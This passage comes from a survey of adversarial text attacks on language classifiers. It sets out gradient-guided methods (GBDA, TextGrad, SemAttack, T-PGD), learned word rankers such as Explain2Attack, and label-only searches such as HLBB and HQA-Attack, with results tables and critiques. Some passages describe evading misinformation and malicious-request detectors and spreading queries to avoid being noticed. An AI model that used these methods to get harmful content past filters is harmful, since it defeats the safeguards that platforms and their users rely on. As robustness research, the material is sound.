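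| Test set and candidates | Leave-one-out | Gradient | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, embedding neighbours | 33.7% (189) | 33.2% (55) | 29.9% (61) |
| Yelp, HowNet | 91.9% (364) | 77.6% (189) | 72.3% (279) |
| MR, HowNet | 53.6% (59) | 56.6% (46) | 48.8% (49) |
| SNLI, HowNet | 84.8% (47) | 68.4% (25) | 82.6% (30) |

On SNLI, the gradient ranking did worse than a random order. This is likely because the size of a gradient measures how sensitive the model is to a change in the direction that affects it most, while the available substitutes may all lie in other directions. Leave-one-out has a similar limitation, but it measures the effect of a real edit.

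### Searching between the words

Attacks on images usually avoid large jumps with projected gradient descent. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats, pulling the image back whenever it strays too far from the original. Every intermediate result is still an image. With text, a point between two embeddings is not a word, so the attacker has to convert the result back into words at some stage, which can undo the attack or produce nonsense.

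GBDA, the attack that Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced, optimises probabilities instead of a single text. Each position in the text has a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The target receives a blend of embeddings weighted by these probabilities, which come from a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

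πᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T).

Here Θᵢⱼ is an adjustable preference for token j at position i, gᵢⱼ is random noise, and T is a temperature. At low temperatures nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the blend resembles real text, but the formula still has a gradient. After adjusting Θ for 100 rounds, GBDA draws up to 100 texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first that fools the target.

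GBDA draws each token independently, so neighbouring tokens may not fit together. To discourage this, the designers add two penalties to the loss that they minimise:

margin + λ_lm × NLL + λ_sim × (1 − BERTScore).

The margin term is positive until the wrong class leads by a set amount. NLL measures how improbable the text is under a language model, and BERTScore compares the new text's meaning with the original's, token by token. Without the NLL penalty, a news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union ended up with the phrases "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With the penalty, the item described "The eurozone Union" holding accession talks with "Barcelona", which is readable but false. In an entailment example, GBDA changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the prediction went from contradiction to entailment. The edit reverses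 the claim, so the new prediction may well be right.

TextGrad, by contrast, limits the choice of tokens before the search begins. A masked language model, which predicts words from their context, proposes the candidates, and Hou and colleagues remove antonyms, stop words and fragments of words. The attack then adjusts a probability zᵢ of editing each position and a probability uᵢⱼ of using each candidate there. At every step it draws 20 actual texts from these probabilities and averages their gradients, so it never has to rely on a blend of words. For fluency, it adds the penalty

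Σᵢ zᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ (ℓ(sᵢⱼ) − ℓ(xᵢ)),

where ℓ measures how badly a token fits its context, xᵢ is the original token and sᵢⱼ is the j-th candidate. The other part of the loss is the gap between the logit of the originally predicted class and the highest of the others, and it drops to zero once the prediction is wrong. From then on, only the fluency penalty steers the search. At the end, TextGrad draws 20 more texts and keeps the successful one with the lowest GPT-2 perplexity.

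*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses even smaller candidate sets, about 12 options per word. It shifts the embeddings slightly and, after each step, replaces every word with the permitted candidate closest to its shifted embedding. A penalty on the size of the shift keeps most words unchanged. The candidates are typos, WordNet synonyms and words that BERT represents similarly in context. To find the last kind, Wang and colleagues collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 22,271 words and looked for words that recur among the 700 nearest embeddings. SemAttack can therefore distinguish senses of a word, offering "skilled" for "experienced" in "experienced sales rep" but "encountered" in "what I've experienced here".

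*Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents T-PGD, which uses hidden states, the numbers a model computes for each word in its intermediate layers. T-PGD shifts the embeddings slightly, runs them through part of BERT and uses BERT's own word-prediction component to convert the resulting hidden states into text. If no word changes, it continues from the shifted embeddings until the small shifts add up to a word change.

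The word-prediction component can also garble words that the attack did not need to change. Yuan and colleagues therefore penalise T-PGD for failing to reproduce the original text. When they dropped the penalty in a test against BERT on SST-2, the success rate rose from 97.0% to 100%, but average similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.79 and the average increase in perplexity rose from 344 to 876. They also replaced the gradient with random noise of comparable size, and the success rate fell to 47.5%, so the direction of the shift matters. These gradients come from the attacker's own BERT model, since T-PGD receives only labels from the target.

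### Results beside score-based attacks

The table compares each attack with a strong score-based one. All the targets are BERT classifiers. The success rates in the GBDA row were calculated from accuracy figures.

| Attack and test set | Success rate | Score-based attack | Quality of the text | Same candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, AG News | 97.4% | BERT-Attack, 88.9% | similarity 0.82, against 0.63 | no |
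| TextGrad, SST-2 | 93.5% | greedy search, 87.8% | perplexity 266, against 428 | yes |
| SemAttack, Yelp | 97.6% | BERT-Attack, 95.4% | perplexity 34, against 31 | no |
| T-PGD, SST-2 | 97.0% | BERT-Attack, 90.4% | similarity 0.92, against 0.81 | no |

GBDA's lead is the hardest to interpret, because it can use the whole vocabulary and has no firm limit on similarity or the number of edits. Its success also depends on the weight of the similarity penalty. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues chose weights between 20 and 200. Hou and colleagues used 200 on AG News because lower values gave very poor text. At that weight, GBDA succeeded on only 70.3% of items.

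The TextGrad comparison is the fairest of the four. TextGrad and the score-based greedy search had the same candidates and could change about a quarter of the text, and the greedy search could use up to 2,000 queries. Against BERT, TextGrad did better on all five test sets, by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Part of the gain came from restarting failed attacks up to ten times. Without restarts, TextGrad fell behind the greedy search on one test set, and with neither restarts nor random drawing of texts, it fell behind on all five. Gradients therefore helped only when combined with a carefully designed search.

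TextGrad's low perplexity is also less impressive than it looks, because the attack selects its final text for low perplexity and the greedy search does not. On AG News, the Bayesian attack by Lee and colleagues, which uses only scores, matched TextGrad's success rate (74.7% versus 74.5%) and produced texts with lower perplexity (147 versus 303).

SemAttack is better evidence that gradients help than its small lead suggests, because it had about 12 candidates per word while BERT-Attack had 48. Both changed just over 4% of the words. SemAttack's advantage grew when the attacker wanted a particular wrong rating out of Yelp's five, such as the highest rating for a very negative review. It then succeeded on 93.8% of reviews, against 71.1% for BERT-Attack. The comparison is imperfect because SemAttack could use typos and the score-based attacks faced a separately trained BERT classifier.

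T-PGD's high similarity comes partly from querying the target only with texts that are more similar to the original than any it has already tried. Against XLNet, another pre-trained model, it averaged 211 queries per SST-2 sentence, compared with 67 for BERT-Attack, but it changed fewer words (14.8% compared with 23.8%).

### How people judged the texts

Wang and colleagues report the most favourable human results. They showed people 50 original Yelp reviews and 50 that SemAttack had altered, and asked them to choose between the correct rating and the wrong rating the attack targeted. Accuracy was 95.6% on the originals and 93.9% on the altered reviews. A similar test on Chinese news headlines gave 94.0% and 93.7%.

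Other gradient-guided attacks did much worse on the short sentences of SST-2. In Yuan and colleagues' study, people gave the original label to 92% of unaltered sentences, 68% of T-PGD's and 48% of BERT-Attack's. They rated the grammar and fluency of T-PGD's sentences 3.52 out of 5 and the originals 4.63. Hou and colleagues took 100 sentences on which both TextGrad and BAE had succeeded and had four people label the altered versions. Their labels matched the originals only 43.5% of the time for TextGrad and 39.75% for BAE. Because SST-2 has two classes, people therefore agreed with the classifier's supposedly wrong prediction more often than with the original label.

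The type of text and the design of the tests explain much of this gap. Yelp reviews in the SemAttack experiments averaged 135 words, so readers who saw a few odd substitutions still had plenty of other evidence of the reviewer's opinion. In a single sentence, one word can determine the whole opinion. The two ratings readers chose between were also usually far apart, so an edit could mislead them only by reversing the whole review. The 93.9% figure shows that long reviews kept their overall sentiment, which is a weaker result than showing that they kept their meaning.

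Results are more consistent when gradient-guided attacks are compared with score-based ones. People labelled T-PGD's sentences correctly more often than BERT-Attack's, and TextGrad's slightly more often than BAE's. However, SemAttack's average rating for language quality was about the same as BERT-Attack's (3.52 and 3.51 out of 5).

### Attention weights

Many language models compute attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the model's representation of the others. An attacker who can read these weights can also use them to rank words. *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024) combines them with leave-one-out importance. To find words that both measures rank as important, the attack adds the two scores for each word in the passage and targets the words with the highest totals.

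Attention scores from a separate model improved the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, which also uses the target's own scores. When they removed the attention scores, the success rate fell by 2%, the edit rate rose by 0.5% and the number of queries rose by 20%. The target's own attention weights might help more, since they describe the model under attack, but this experiment didn't test them.

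### More recent comparisons

Two recent tests of attacks that rank words by gradients gave conflicting results. In the 2025 experiment on transfer learning, A2T did far worse than TextFooler, probably partly because Yoo and Qi had made A2T's constraints strict to improve the quality of its texts.

*WADBERT* (2026) tests a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests and finds it reasonably robust to four black-box attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, but less robust to A2T-MLM. This version of A2T takes its substitutes from a masked language model, so the ranking may not be the only reason for its strength. The stronger attacks also tended to make larger changes and produce less similar text. The evaluation did not ensure that altered requests were still valid and harmful, so some that evaded the detector may have been useless to an attacker.

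Research on large language models has concentrated on attacks that use only the model's output scores or labels, according to *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025). The gradient attacks in this section were all tested on much smaller models, mostly BERT and related models, and their advantage over score-based attacks may differ on larger ones.

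## Training a word ranker on the target's own answers

TextFooler ranks the words of each text from scratch, using about one query per word. Much the same words affect a sentiment classifier's output from review to review, so an attacker could instead train a separate model, a word ranker, to predict which words matter. The trained ranker can rank the words of a new text without querying the target. The number of queries this saves depends on the ranker's accuracy and how many queries its training uses.

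### Teaching a network to pick words

The best-known rankers of this kind build on L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning to Explain* to show which parts of an input a model's prediction depends on. L2X trains two neural networks together. The first, called the selector, takes the whole text, gives each word a weight and picks k words. The second takes only those k words and predicts the answer that the model being explained gives for the whole text. Training adjusts both networks to make that prediction more accurate, so the selector learns to pick informative words.

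Formally, L2X looks for the k words X_S with the highest mutual information I(X_S; Y), which measures how much knowing those words reduces uncertainty about the model's answer Y. Computing this exactly is impractical, so L2X maximises the average over all texts X of

Σ_y P(y | X) log g(y | X_S),

where P(y | X) is the probability that the explained model gives to class y for the whole text, and g(y | X_S) is the second network's estimate from the chosen words. Picking words is an all-or-nothing choice with no gradient, so during training L2X blends words with the Gumbel-softmax formula that GBDA uses for tokens.

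The chosen words carry much of the information. In a test on IMDB with k set to 10, the classifier being explained gave more than 90% of reviews the same label from the ten chosen words alone as from the full review. People who saw only those words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time.

### Explain2Attack

Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, turned L2X into an attack. They assume that the attacker doesn't have the target's training data and therefore uses a substitute dataset from a similar domain, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on a classifier of film reviews. The attack has three steps:

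1. The attacker trains a selector together with a substitute classifier, which learns to predict the substitute dataset's own labels from the k chosen words.
2. The attacker discards the substitute classifier and uses the selector's weights to rank the words of each text to be attacked.
3. The attacker replaces words in that order as TextFooler does, testing synonyms against the target's scores.

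Ranking therefore needs no queries, but the attack still needs score access for step 3. The attacker saves about one query per word if the new ranking is as good as the old one.

The table compares TextFooler (left of each arrow) with Explain2Attack (right). WordCNN and WordLSTM are older and smaller networks than BERT. The Amazon texts are film reviews averaging 100 words.

| Target and test set | After-attack accuracy | Queries | Words changed |
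|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 11.88% → 11.32% | 980.5 → 873.5 | 18.7 → 22.0 |
| BERT, MR | 13.59% → 13.34% | 181.6 → 184.1 | 4.2 → 4.8 |
| WordCNN, IMDB | 0.60% → 0.61% | 444.0 → 404.5 | 5.8 → 9.1 |
| WordCNN, MR | 1.50% → 1.31% | 112.8 → 108.7 | 2.3 → 2.8 |
| WordCNN, Amazon | 3.92% → 3.97% | 378.7 → 349.4 | 5.0 → 6.5 |
| WordLSTM, IMDB | 0.04% → 0.06% | 500.2 → 440.5 | 7.6 → 11.3 |
| WordLSTM, MR | 2.06% → 2.27% | 117.5 → 114.2 | 2.5 → 2.9 |
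| WordLSTM, Amazon | 2.15% → 2.38% | 392.7 → 369.3 | 7.0 → 8.7 |

Explain2Attack succeeded about as often as TextFooler and used fewer queries in seven of the eight tests, but the saving never exceeded 12%. Skipping the leave-one-out ranking should save about 215 queries on an average IMDB review, but the attack saved only 107 against BERT, 60 against WordLSTM and 40 against WordCNN. This is probably because the learned ranking is less accurate, so the attack uses many of the saved queries to test substitutes for words that matter less. Explain2Attack also changed more words than TextFooler in all eight tests, and 57% more in the worst case.

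The 2020 paper also reports queries per changed word, and Explain2Attack does better than TextFooler on this measure every time. But an attack can lower this number simply by changing more words. On MR against BERT, Explain2Attack used slightly more queries than TextFooler but fewer per changed word (38.6 against 43.5).

The extra changes can also damage the text. In one successful attack on an MR sentence, "what this movie thinks it is about" became "what this cinematography concepts it is about".

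The comparison lacks a control that replaces words in random order, which would need neither training nor ranking queries. Yoo and colleagues tested this against BERT on Yelp with WordNet synonyms. Random order succeeded on 53.9% of reviews with 118 queries, while leave-one-out ranking succeeded on 54.3% with 238. This reduction of about half is far larger than any the trained selector achieved, though their attacks had different constraints from Explain2Attack.

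### How a selector can cheat

A substitute classifier can predict well even if the selector hasn't found the important words. The selector processes the whole text, so it can infer the label and encode it in the words it selects. For example, it might pick "the" from every positive review and "a" from every negative one. The substitute classifier would learn this code and predict the labels correctly, but the attacker's ranking would have useless words at the top.

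Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that L2X can encode the answer in its choice of features. They trained it to pick a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its second network identified the digit from that pixel with 96% accuracy. One pixel can't contain enough information about a digit's shape to allow this, so the pixel's position must have conveyed the answer. They also proved that selectors of this type can leave out features whose only role is to determine which other features matter.

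Jethani and colleagues did not test text attacks, and the attack results suggest that the selectors in Explain2Attack learned at least something useful or did little harm. The finding by Jethani and colleagues still means that a ranker has to be judged by how well it guides an attack, preferably compared with a random ranking.

### Adding the target's probabilities

Explain2Attack trains its selector on labels from a different dataset, without any information about how the target behaves. Hossam and colleagues presented a revised version at a 2021 workshop, arguing that the original gave up useful information to reduce queries. The revision replaces the substitute labels with the target's own probabilities. This makes the attack more similar to L2X, which learns from the outputs of the model it explains.

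In the first version of the revised attack, the attacker sends the substitute sentences to the target and records its probabilities. Let Sel(X) be the words that the selector picks from X, F_b the substitute classifier and F the target. Training minimises

L₁ = E ‖F_b(Sel(X_b)) − F(X_b)‖²,

where E stands for the average over sentences X_b in the substitute dataset. If the target gives a review probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the substitute classifier gives 0.6 and 0.4 after seeing the chosen words, the loss for that review is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The target's probabilities are most helpful on reviews that the target misjudges. There the original labels would teach the selector to find the words that reveal the right answer, when the attacker wants the words that produced the target's answer.

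Squared error and KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, both use the probabilities of all the classes. Hossam and colleagues chose squared error on the mistaken ground that losses such as KL divergence do not. All their tests had only two classes, so either probability determines the other anyway.

The other version is for an attacker who has some of the target's test sentences. The target labels 5,000 of the 25,000 sentences in the test set, and the printed loss is

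L₂ = E ‖F_b(Sel(X_b)) − F(X_t)‖²,

where X_b comes from the substitute dataset and X_t from the target's test set. The equation thus compares the substitute classifier's output for one sentence with the target's output for a different one. If the pairs are random, the loss splits into two parts:

L₂ = E ‖F_b(Sel(X_b)) − m‖² + E ‖F(X_t) − m‖²,

where m is the target's average output over the test sentences. Training can't affect the second part. It can reduce the first part to zero by making the substitute classifier answer m for every sentence, which with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews would be about 50% positive. The substitute classifier can give that answer whatever words it sees, so the selector learns nothing about which words matter. Fixed pairs wouldn't help, because the networks could at best memorise arbitrary matches.

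The mismatch doesn't look like a simple misprint. Hossam and colleagues say that the test sentences could in principle replace X_b in the equation, but that using other data still improves the results. But their program may have paired sentences in a way the equation leaves out.

### What the revision gained

The table gives all the results from the 2021 paper's two main comparisons. Each cell shows accuracy after the attack, followed by the average number of queries per attack.

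| Target and test set | Clean accuracy | Original Explain2Attack | Target's outputs on substitute sentences | Target's outputs on test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, IMDB | 87.32% | 0.59%, 402.5 | 0.57%, 345.6 | 0.56%, 382.6 |
| WordCNN, Amazon | 90.16% | 4.12%, 351.7 | 4.11%, 337.8 | 4.05%, 352.2 |
| WordLSTM, IMDB | 88.78% | 0.05%, 440.2 | 0.08%, 652.7 | 0.05%, 444.4 |
| WordLSTM, Amazon | 91.44% | 2.51%, 368.7 | 2.37%, 336.0 | 2.34%, 357.2 |

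The largest improvement over the original attack was a drop in after-attack accuracy of 0.17 percentage points, from 2.51% to 2.34%, or 17 more successes per 10,000 reviews. There was little room for more because the original attack already succeeded on 95.4% to 99.9% of the reviews that the targets had classified correctly.

Differences this small may also be noise. For the original Explain2Attack against WordCNN on Amazon reviews, the 2020 paper reports an after-attack accuracy of 3.97%, while the 2021 paper reports 4.12%. That gap is nearly as large as the biggest improvement, and 3.97% is a better result than that of either revised version.

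Query counts are a better test of the ranking, and they are mixed. With the substitute sentences, queries fell by 14% for WordCNN on IMDB, 4% for WordCNN on Amazon and 9% for WordLSTM on Amazon. For WordLSTM on IMDB they rose by 48%, from 440.2 to 652.7, well above the 500.2 that TextFooler needed in the 2020 test. Averaged over the four cases, the revised attack needed 418 queries and the original needed 391. A selector that passes on the target's answers in code could cause such a failure, but the experiment doesn't show whether this happened.

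With the test sentences, queries fell in only two of the four cases, by 4.9% and 3.1%, and rose by 1% or less in the other two. If the training followed the printed equation, the selector had nothing useful to learn from, yet it did about as well as the original. This would suggest the original ranking was not much better than an arbitrary one.

More data from the target didn't clearly help either. Hossam and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 test sentences and mostly got the best results with 15,000 or fewer. They suggest there may be a limit to how many test sentences are useful, or that the pattern is specific to these datasets.

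The 2021 paper reports no measure of fluency or meaning in its main results or appendix. It also omits the number of changed words, which the 2020 paper reported and which was Explain2Attack's main weakness. The attack takes its replacement step from the original attack, which requires a minimum similarity to the starting text, but readers can't tell whether using fewer queries meant changing more words.

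Fixing the number of edits would show a ranking's quality more clearly. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar comparison, between a search that queries the target about each word and a pair of trained networks that learn which words to replace and what to replace them with. When each attack could change two words of an IMDB review, the search cut the classifier's accuracy by 75% and the networks cut it by 25%, even though the networks were trained using the target's gradients. Once trained, the networks were much faster than the search.

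The two attacks in that test chose replacements from the 500 most frequent words and did not require synonyms, so "a rather less than subtle allusion" could become "a rather less than worst allusion". Even so, people's accuracy fell only modestly on reviews that both attacks had altered successfully, by 10.5% for the search and 7.5% for the trained networks.

### When training pays for itself

The query counts in the 2021 paper leave out the queries that went into training the selector. If training takes T queries and then saves s queries per attack, the attacker breaks even after

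N = T / s

attacks. The table works this out for each case in which the revised attack saved queries. For the substitute sentences, it assumes that the attacker sends the target the whole training set, which has 560,000 reviews for Yelp and 25,000 for IMDB.

| Target and test set | Sentences sent to the target | Training queries | Saving per attack | Attacks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, IMDB | test sentences | 5,000 | 19.9 | about 251 |
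| WordLSTM, Amazon | test sentences | 5,000 | 11.5 | about 435 |
| WordLSTM, Amazon | IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 32.7 | about 765 |
| WordCNN, Amazon | IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 13.9 | about 1,800 |
| WordCNN, IMDB | Yelp reviews | 560,000 | 56.9 | about 9,840 |

In the other three cases the revised attack needed more queries than the original, so the attacker never recovers the queries used for training. Where the revised attack does save queries overall, the saving is small. After 1,000 attacks on WordCNN with IMDB reviews, the attacker would have used 5,000 queries for training and saved 19,900, a net saving of 3.7%.

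Hossam and colleagues acknowledge the overhead but argue that the later savings may be worth more as the number of attacks grows. Training queries may also be easier to hide. A leave-one-out ranking sends the target about 200 near-copies of one review, which a monitoring system could notice, while 5,000 different reviews could pass for ordinary use. In *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, Li and Yang (2022) estimate that 1,000 queries of 500 characters to Google's text classification service would cost $0.50 to $1, so 5,000 such queries would cost only $2.50 to $5.

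### Learning from queries the attack makes anyway

Li and Yang avoid a separate training stage by reusing results that most attackers discard. Every attack produces dozens or hundreds of altered texts that either fool the target or don't. Li and Yang fit a logistic regression to these results, which gives each word a coefficient for how strongly it is associated with success. The attacker ranks the words of the first text by the usual leave-one-out method, then ranks the words of later texts by their coefficients, refitting the model as new results come in. Ranking by coefficients requires only a record of which attempts succeeded.

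The attack also uses the target's scores to narrow the choice of synonyms within each text. When a replacement lowers the score, the attack records the direction from the old word's embedding to the new one's. For the next word, it takes the 100 nearest synonyms but tests only the 30 whose direction best matches that of the most effective replacement so far.

Li and Yang added both techniques to TextFooler and attacked 1,000 texts from each of three test sets, with BERT as the target.

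| Test set | After-attack accuracy | Edit rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 13.6% → 13.4% | 6.1% → 6.1% | 1,134 → 404 |
| Yelp | 6.6% → 2.7% | 13.9% → 13.7% | 827 → 471 |
| AG News | 12.5% → 12.2% | 22.0% → 26.6% | 357 → 188 |

Queries fell by 43% to 64%. This is the full saving, because the ranker learned only from the attacks themselves and needed no extra training queries. It is far larger than any saving in the 2021 experiments by Hossam and colleagues, although the targets and starting attacks differ.

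Like Explain2Attack's ranking, however, the learned ranking leads the attack to change more words. On IMDB, using it alone cut the queries to 430 but raised the edit rate from 6.1% to 8.7%. Narrowing the synonyms alone took 829 queries and lowered the edit rate to 4.2%. The two effects roughly cancel out, so the combined attack matches TextFooler's edit rate on IMDB. Li and Yang report no measure of fluency or similarity.

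*BufferSearch*, by Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), also reuses past results, combining them with a statistical test to decide when the attacker can skip a query. They report that it achieves success rates close to those of other attacks while using far fewer queries, and that it has a severalfold advantage when the query budget is tight.

### Learning a whole attack policy

An attacker can learn which edits to make as well as which words to edit. XARELLO, which Przybyła, McGill and Saggion presented in *Know Thine Enemy* (2024), does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and uses the rewards to learn a policy, a rule for choosing the next action. XARELLO attacks classifiers that detect misinformation. It learns from the target's probabilities over many texts, which lets it adapt its edits to that classifier's weaknesses. The selector that Hossam and colleagues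 trained learns only to rank words, so their attack must search for substitutes again for every text.

XARELLO, like that selector, has to query the target many times during training. An attacker who wants to get thousands of posts past one platform's filter could spread those queries over all the posts, while someone with a single article to publish would have to make them all for that article.

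Reinforcement learning can improve an attack's success rate and efficiency once the policy has learned enough. Zang and colleagues trained an attack on its earlier attempts and found that it succeeded more often and was more efficient than recent alternatives on sentiment, topic and entailment tasks.

*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) is an attack that uses language models to rewrite false claims so that misinformation detectors accept them. It avoids reinforcement learning because that method works best with frequent, informative rewards and needs a query to the detector at every training step. Commercial services charge for each query and limit how fast customers can send them.

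## The case for label-only attacks: searching without scores

Most of the attacks described so far rely on seeing the target's probability scores change. Researchers who build label-only attacks object that a real target would usually hide these scores. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* calls it unrealistic to assume that they are available, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state in *HQA-Attack* that most commercial services don't give them to users. The papers offer little evidence for this. In *LimeAttack*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) cite *TextHoaxer*, by Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022), for the claim, but *TextHoaxer* gives no source for it.

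The other objection is that real attackers can make only a few queries. Each one costs money, and Guo and colleagues add that sending many similar inputs could expose the attacker.

The same researchers claim that a good search makes up for the missing scores. The first attack of this kind, the 2020 genetic attack that later papers call HLBB, already seemed to show this. It cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 1.1% by changing 3.1% of the words, while TextFooler, which uses scores, cut it to 13.6% by changing 6.1%. On MR, Yelp, AG News and Yahoo, HLBB also reduced BERT's accuracy more than TextFooler did and changed fewer words.

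### Over-editing first, repairing afterwards

With labels alone, TextFooler would give nearly every word an importance of zero, because deleting a single word rarely changes the label. Learning the ranking doesn't easily solve this either. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the reinforcement-learning attack by Zang and colleagues does well with scores but poorly with labels.

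HLBB avoids the problem by first editing the text so heavily that the label changes. From then on, every query gives a useful answer, because the attacker can undo an edit and see whether the prediction is still wrong. The steps are as follows, with an invented example in which a classifier rates "A moving and beautifully acted drama about loss that stays with you for days" as positive:

1. HLBB picks 30% of the positions at random and replaces the words there one at a time with random synonyms, querying the target after each replacement. Here the label turns negative after the fourth, at "A stirring and beautifully behaved theatre about deficit that stays with you for days".
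2. It puts each original word back separately and queries the target. The label stays negative with "moving", "drama" or "loss" restored, but "acted" makes it positive again.
3. It restores the harmless words for good, starting with the one that most improves the similarity to the original. "Loss" and "drama" go back in. With "moving" restored as well, the label would turn positive, so "stirring" stays.
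4. It looks for better substitutes for "stirring" and "behaved", accepting only those that keep the label negative.

The first three steps take 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 queries. The attacker measures similarity with its own sentence encoder, which uses no queries, so similarity can guide the search in place of the target's score. The attacker queries the target only to check that each version is still misclassified.

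The first step of this scheme determines the success rate. If random replacement never changes the label, the attack fails, and if it does, the attack has already succeeded and later steps can only improve the text. *LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls the success rate of the random start an upper bound, though this holds only for attacks that begin this way. Researchers comparing such attacks therefore usually give them all the same random start, and hence the same success rate, and compare only the quality of the text.

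### Four ways to repair the text

HLBB uses a genetic search for the fourth step. It creates up to 30 versions of the text, each with a better word at one of the changed positions. It picks two parents, favouring those most similar to the original, and builds new versions by taking each word at random from either parent. After dropping versions that no longer fool the target, it improves another position in each of the rest, for up to 100 rounds.

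Restoring original words before the genetic search accounts for about 83% of the total reduction in changed words on both Yelp and IMDB reviews. On Yelp, the random start changed 24.3% of the words, restoring originals lowered this to 9.7%, and the genetic search lowered it to 6.7%. On IMDB, the figures were 20.1%, 6.0% and 3.1%. The genetic search can also restore words, and without the separate restoring step it reached 7.2% on Yelp and 4.2% on IMDB, but it ran at least five times slower.

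The genetic search also uses many queries. Improving one position can mean testing the original word and 50 synonyms, and HLBB may do this 25 times per position. For a text with three changed words, that is up to 3 × 25 × 51 = 3,825 queries. HLBB's comparison with TextFooler gives no query counts, so it shows that labels are enough for an attacker with plenty of queries, but not that they are as efficient as scores. Unlike TextFooler, HLBB sets no minimum similarity to the original text, although it filters out texts with more than 25% of their words changed.

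TextHoaxer saves queries by improving a single text. It describes the edits by a list of vectors pᵢ, each the embedding of the substitute at position i minus that of the original word, and searches for vectors that minimise

−λ₁ sim(x, x') + λ₂ Σ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃ Σ|γᵢ|,

where γᵢ is the length of pᵢ. The first term rewards similarity between the whole texts, the second keeps each substitute close to the word it replaces, and the third pushes the attack to leave words unchanged. Ye, Miao and colleagues set the weights to 1, 0.1 and 0.1. At each step, TextHoaxer shifts all the vectors slightly in a random direction, converts the result to the nearest synonyms and measures the similarity again. If it has risen, the attack moves the vectors that way, and if it has fallen, the opposite way.

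A random direction may not lead to any real synonym, so LeapAttack uses the directions of actual synonyms instead. For each changed word, it tries k synonyms and records the difference dₗ between each one's embedding and that of the current word. It sets μₗ to +1 if the target is still wrong and −1 if it is right again, and estimates a gradient from the labels alone:

g = (1/(k−1)) Σₗ (μₗ − μ̄) dₗ,

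where μ̄ is the average of the μₗ. Suppose, in an invented case with two-number embeddings, that the differences (0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.3) keep the target wrong, and that (−0.3, 0.2) and (−0.1, −0.2) make it right. Then μ̄ is 0 and g is (1.0, −0.2)/3, or about (0.33, −0.07). LeapAttack switches to the synonym that lies most nearly in that direction, which may be one it has not tried.

If all k synonyms give the same label, every μₗ equals the average and g is zero. The attack therefore needs a text that is close to being classified correctly, so it restores as many original words as it can before each estimate.

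HQA-Attack changes both stages. HLBB decides the order of restoration once, but each restored word changes how much the others would help, so HQA-Attack recalculates the order every time. It then improves each remaining substitute in three steps:

1. It tests five random synonyms on the target and keeps the most similar one that still fools it.
2. It takes five synonyms of that word and checks, without any queries, which directions in the embedding space raise the similarity to the original text.
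3. It looks for a synonym of the original word in the best direction that also keeps the target wrong.

This usually avoids testing all 50 synonyms, though in the worst case the last step goes through the whole list.

Liu and colleagues compared all four attacks on BERT with 1,000 queries per text and no stated limit on edits. Each cell shows the similarity to the original (0 to 100), then the edit rate.

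| Attack | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 62.5, 14.5% | 60.5, 17.8% | 71.9, 10.4% | 83.2, 5.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 67.3, 11.9% | 63.2, 15.8% | 73.8, 9.6% | 84.7, 5.2% |
| LeapAttack | 61.6, 14.6% | 62.6, 16.1% | 72.7, 9.9% | 84.0, 5.0% |
| HQA-Attack | 74.2, 11.1% | 73.8, 11.0% | 81.9, 6.8% | 89.2, 3.6% |

Accuracy after the attack was between 0.1% and 2.8%, and was the same for all four attacks because they shared a random start. HQA-Attack clearly produced the best texts by these measures. LeapAttack's designers had reported the highest similarity in most of their own tests, but here LeapAttack ranked below the older TextHoaxer on all four test sets.

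Readers may not notice gains of a few points in similarity. When Ye, Miao and colleagues asked people to rank texts from six attacks by how well the texts kept the original meaning, TextHoaxer and HLBB got the same average rank, 3.39. The worst of the six averaged 3.67. The study used only 20 original texts, so it could have missed small differences.

### What happens when queries run out

A score-based attack that runs out of queries has usually changed only a few words and failed. An attack that over-edits first has usually succeeded by that point, but it may not have had enough queries to repair the text.

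In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the random start changed 38.6% of the words in Yelp reviews when WordCNN was the target, or about 59 words in a 152-word review. They describe this start without HLBB's 30% limit. Changing the 59 words takes 59 queries, testing each original word takes another 59, and restoring all but about ten takes roughly 49 more, for a total of about 167. A budget of 200 leaves about 33 queries to improve the remaining substitutes. HQA-Attack's more careful restoration can take far more queries. It needs about one query per word if every restoration succeeds at the first try, but if each round has to test all the remaining words, 59 words take 59 × 60/2 = 1,770 queries.

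Guo and colleagues measured the effect of the query budget on Yelp with BERT as the target. With 200 queries, HLBB changed 34.2% of the words, HQA-Attack 23.7%, LeapAttack 23.0% and TextHoaxer 17.2%. With 600 queries, these figures fell to 20.2%, 12.9%, 12.6% and 11.3%, while the success rate rose only from 97.1% to 99.6%. TextFooler changed about 8% of the words at both budgets, but its success rate rose from 32.2% to 80.1%.

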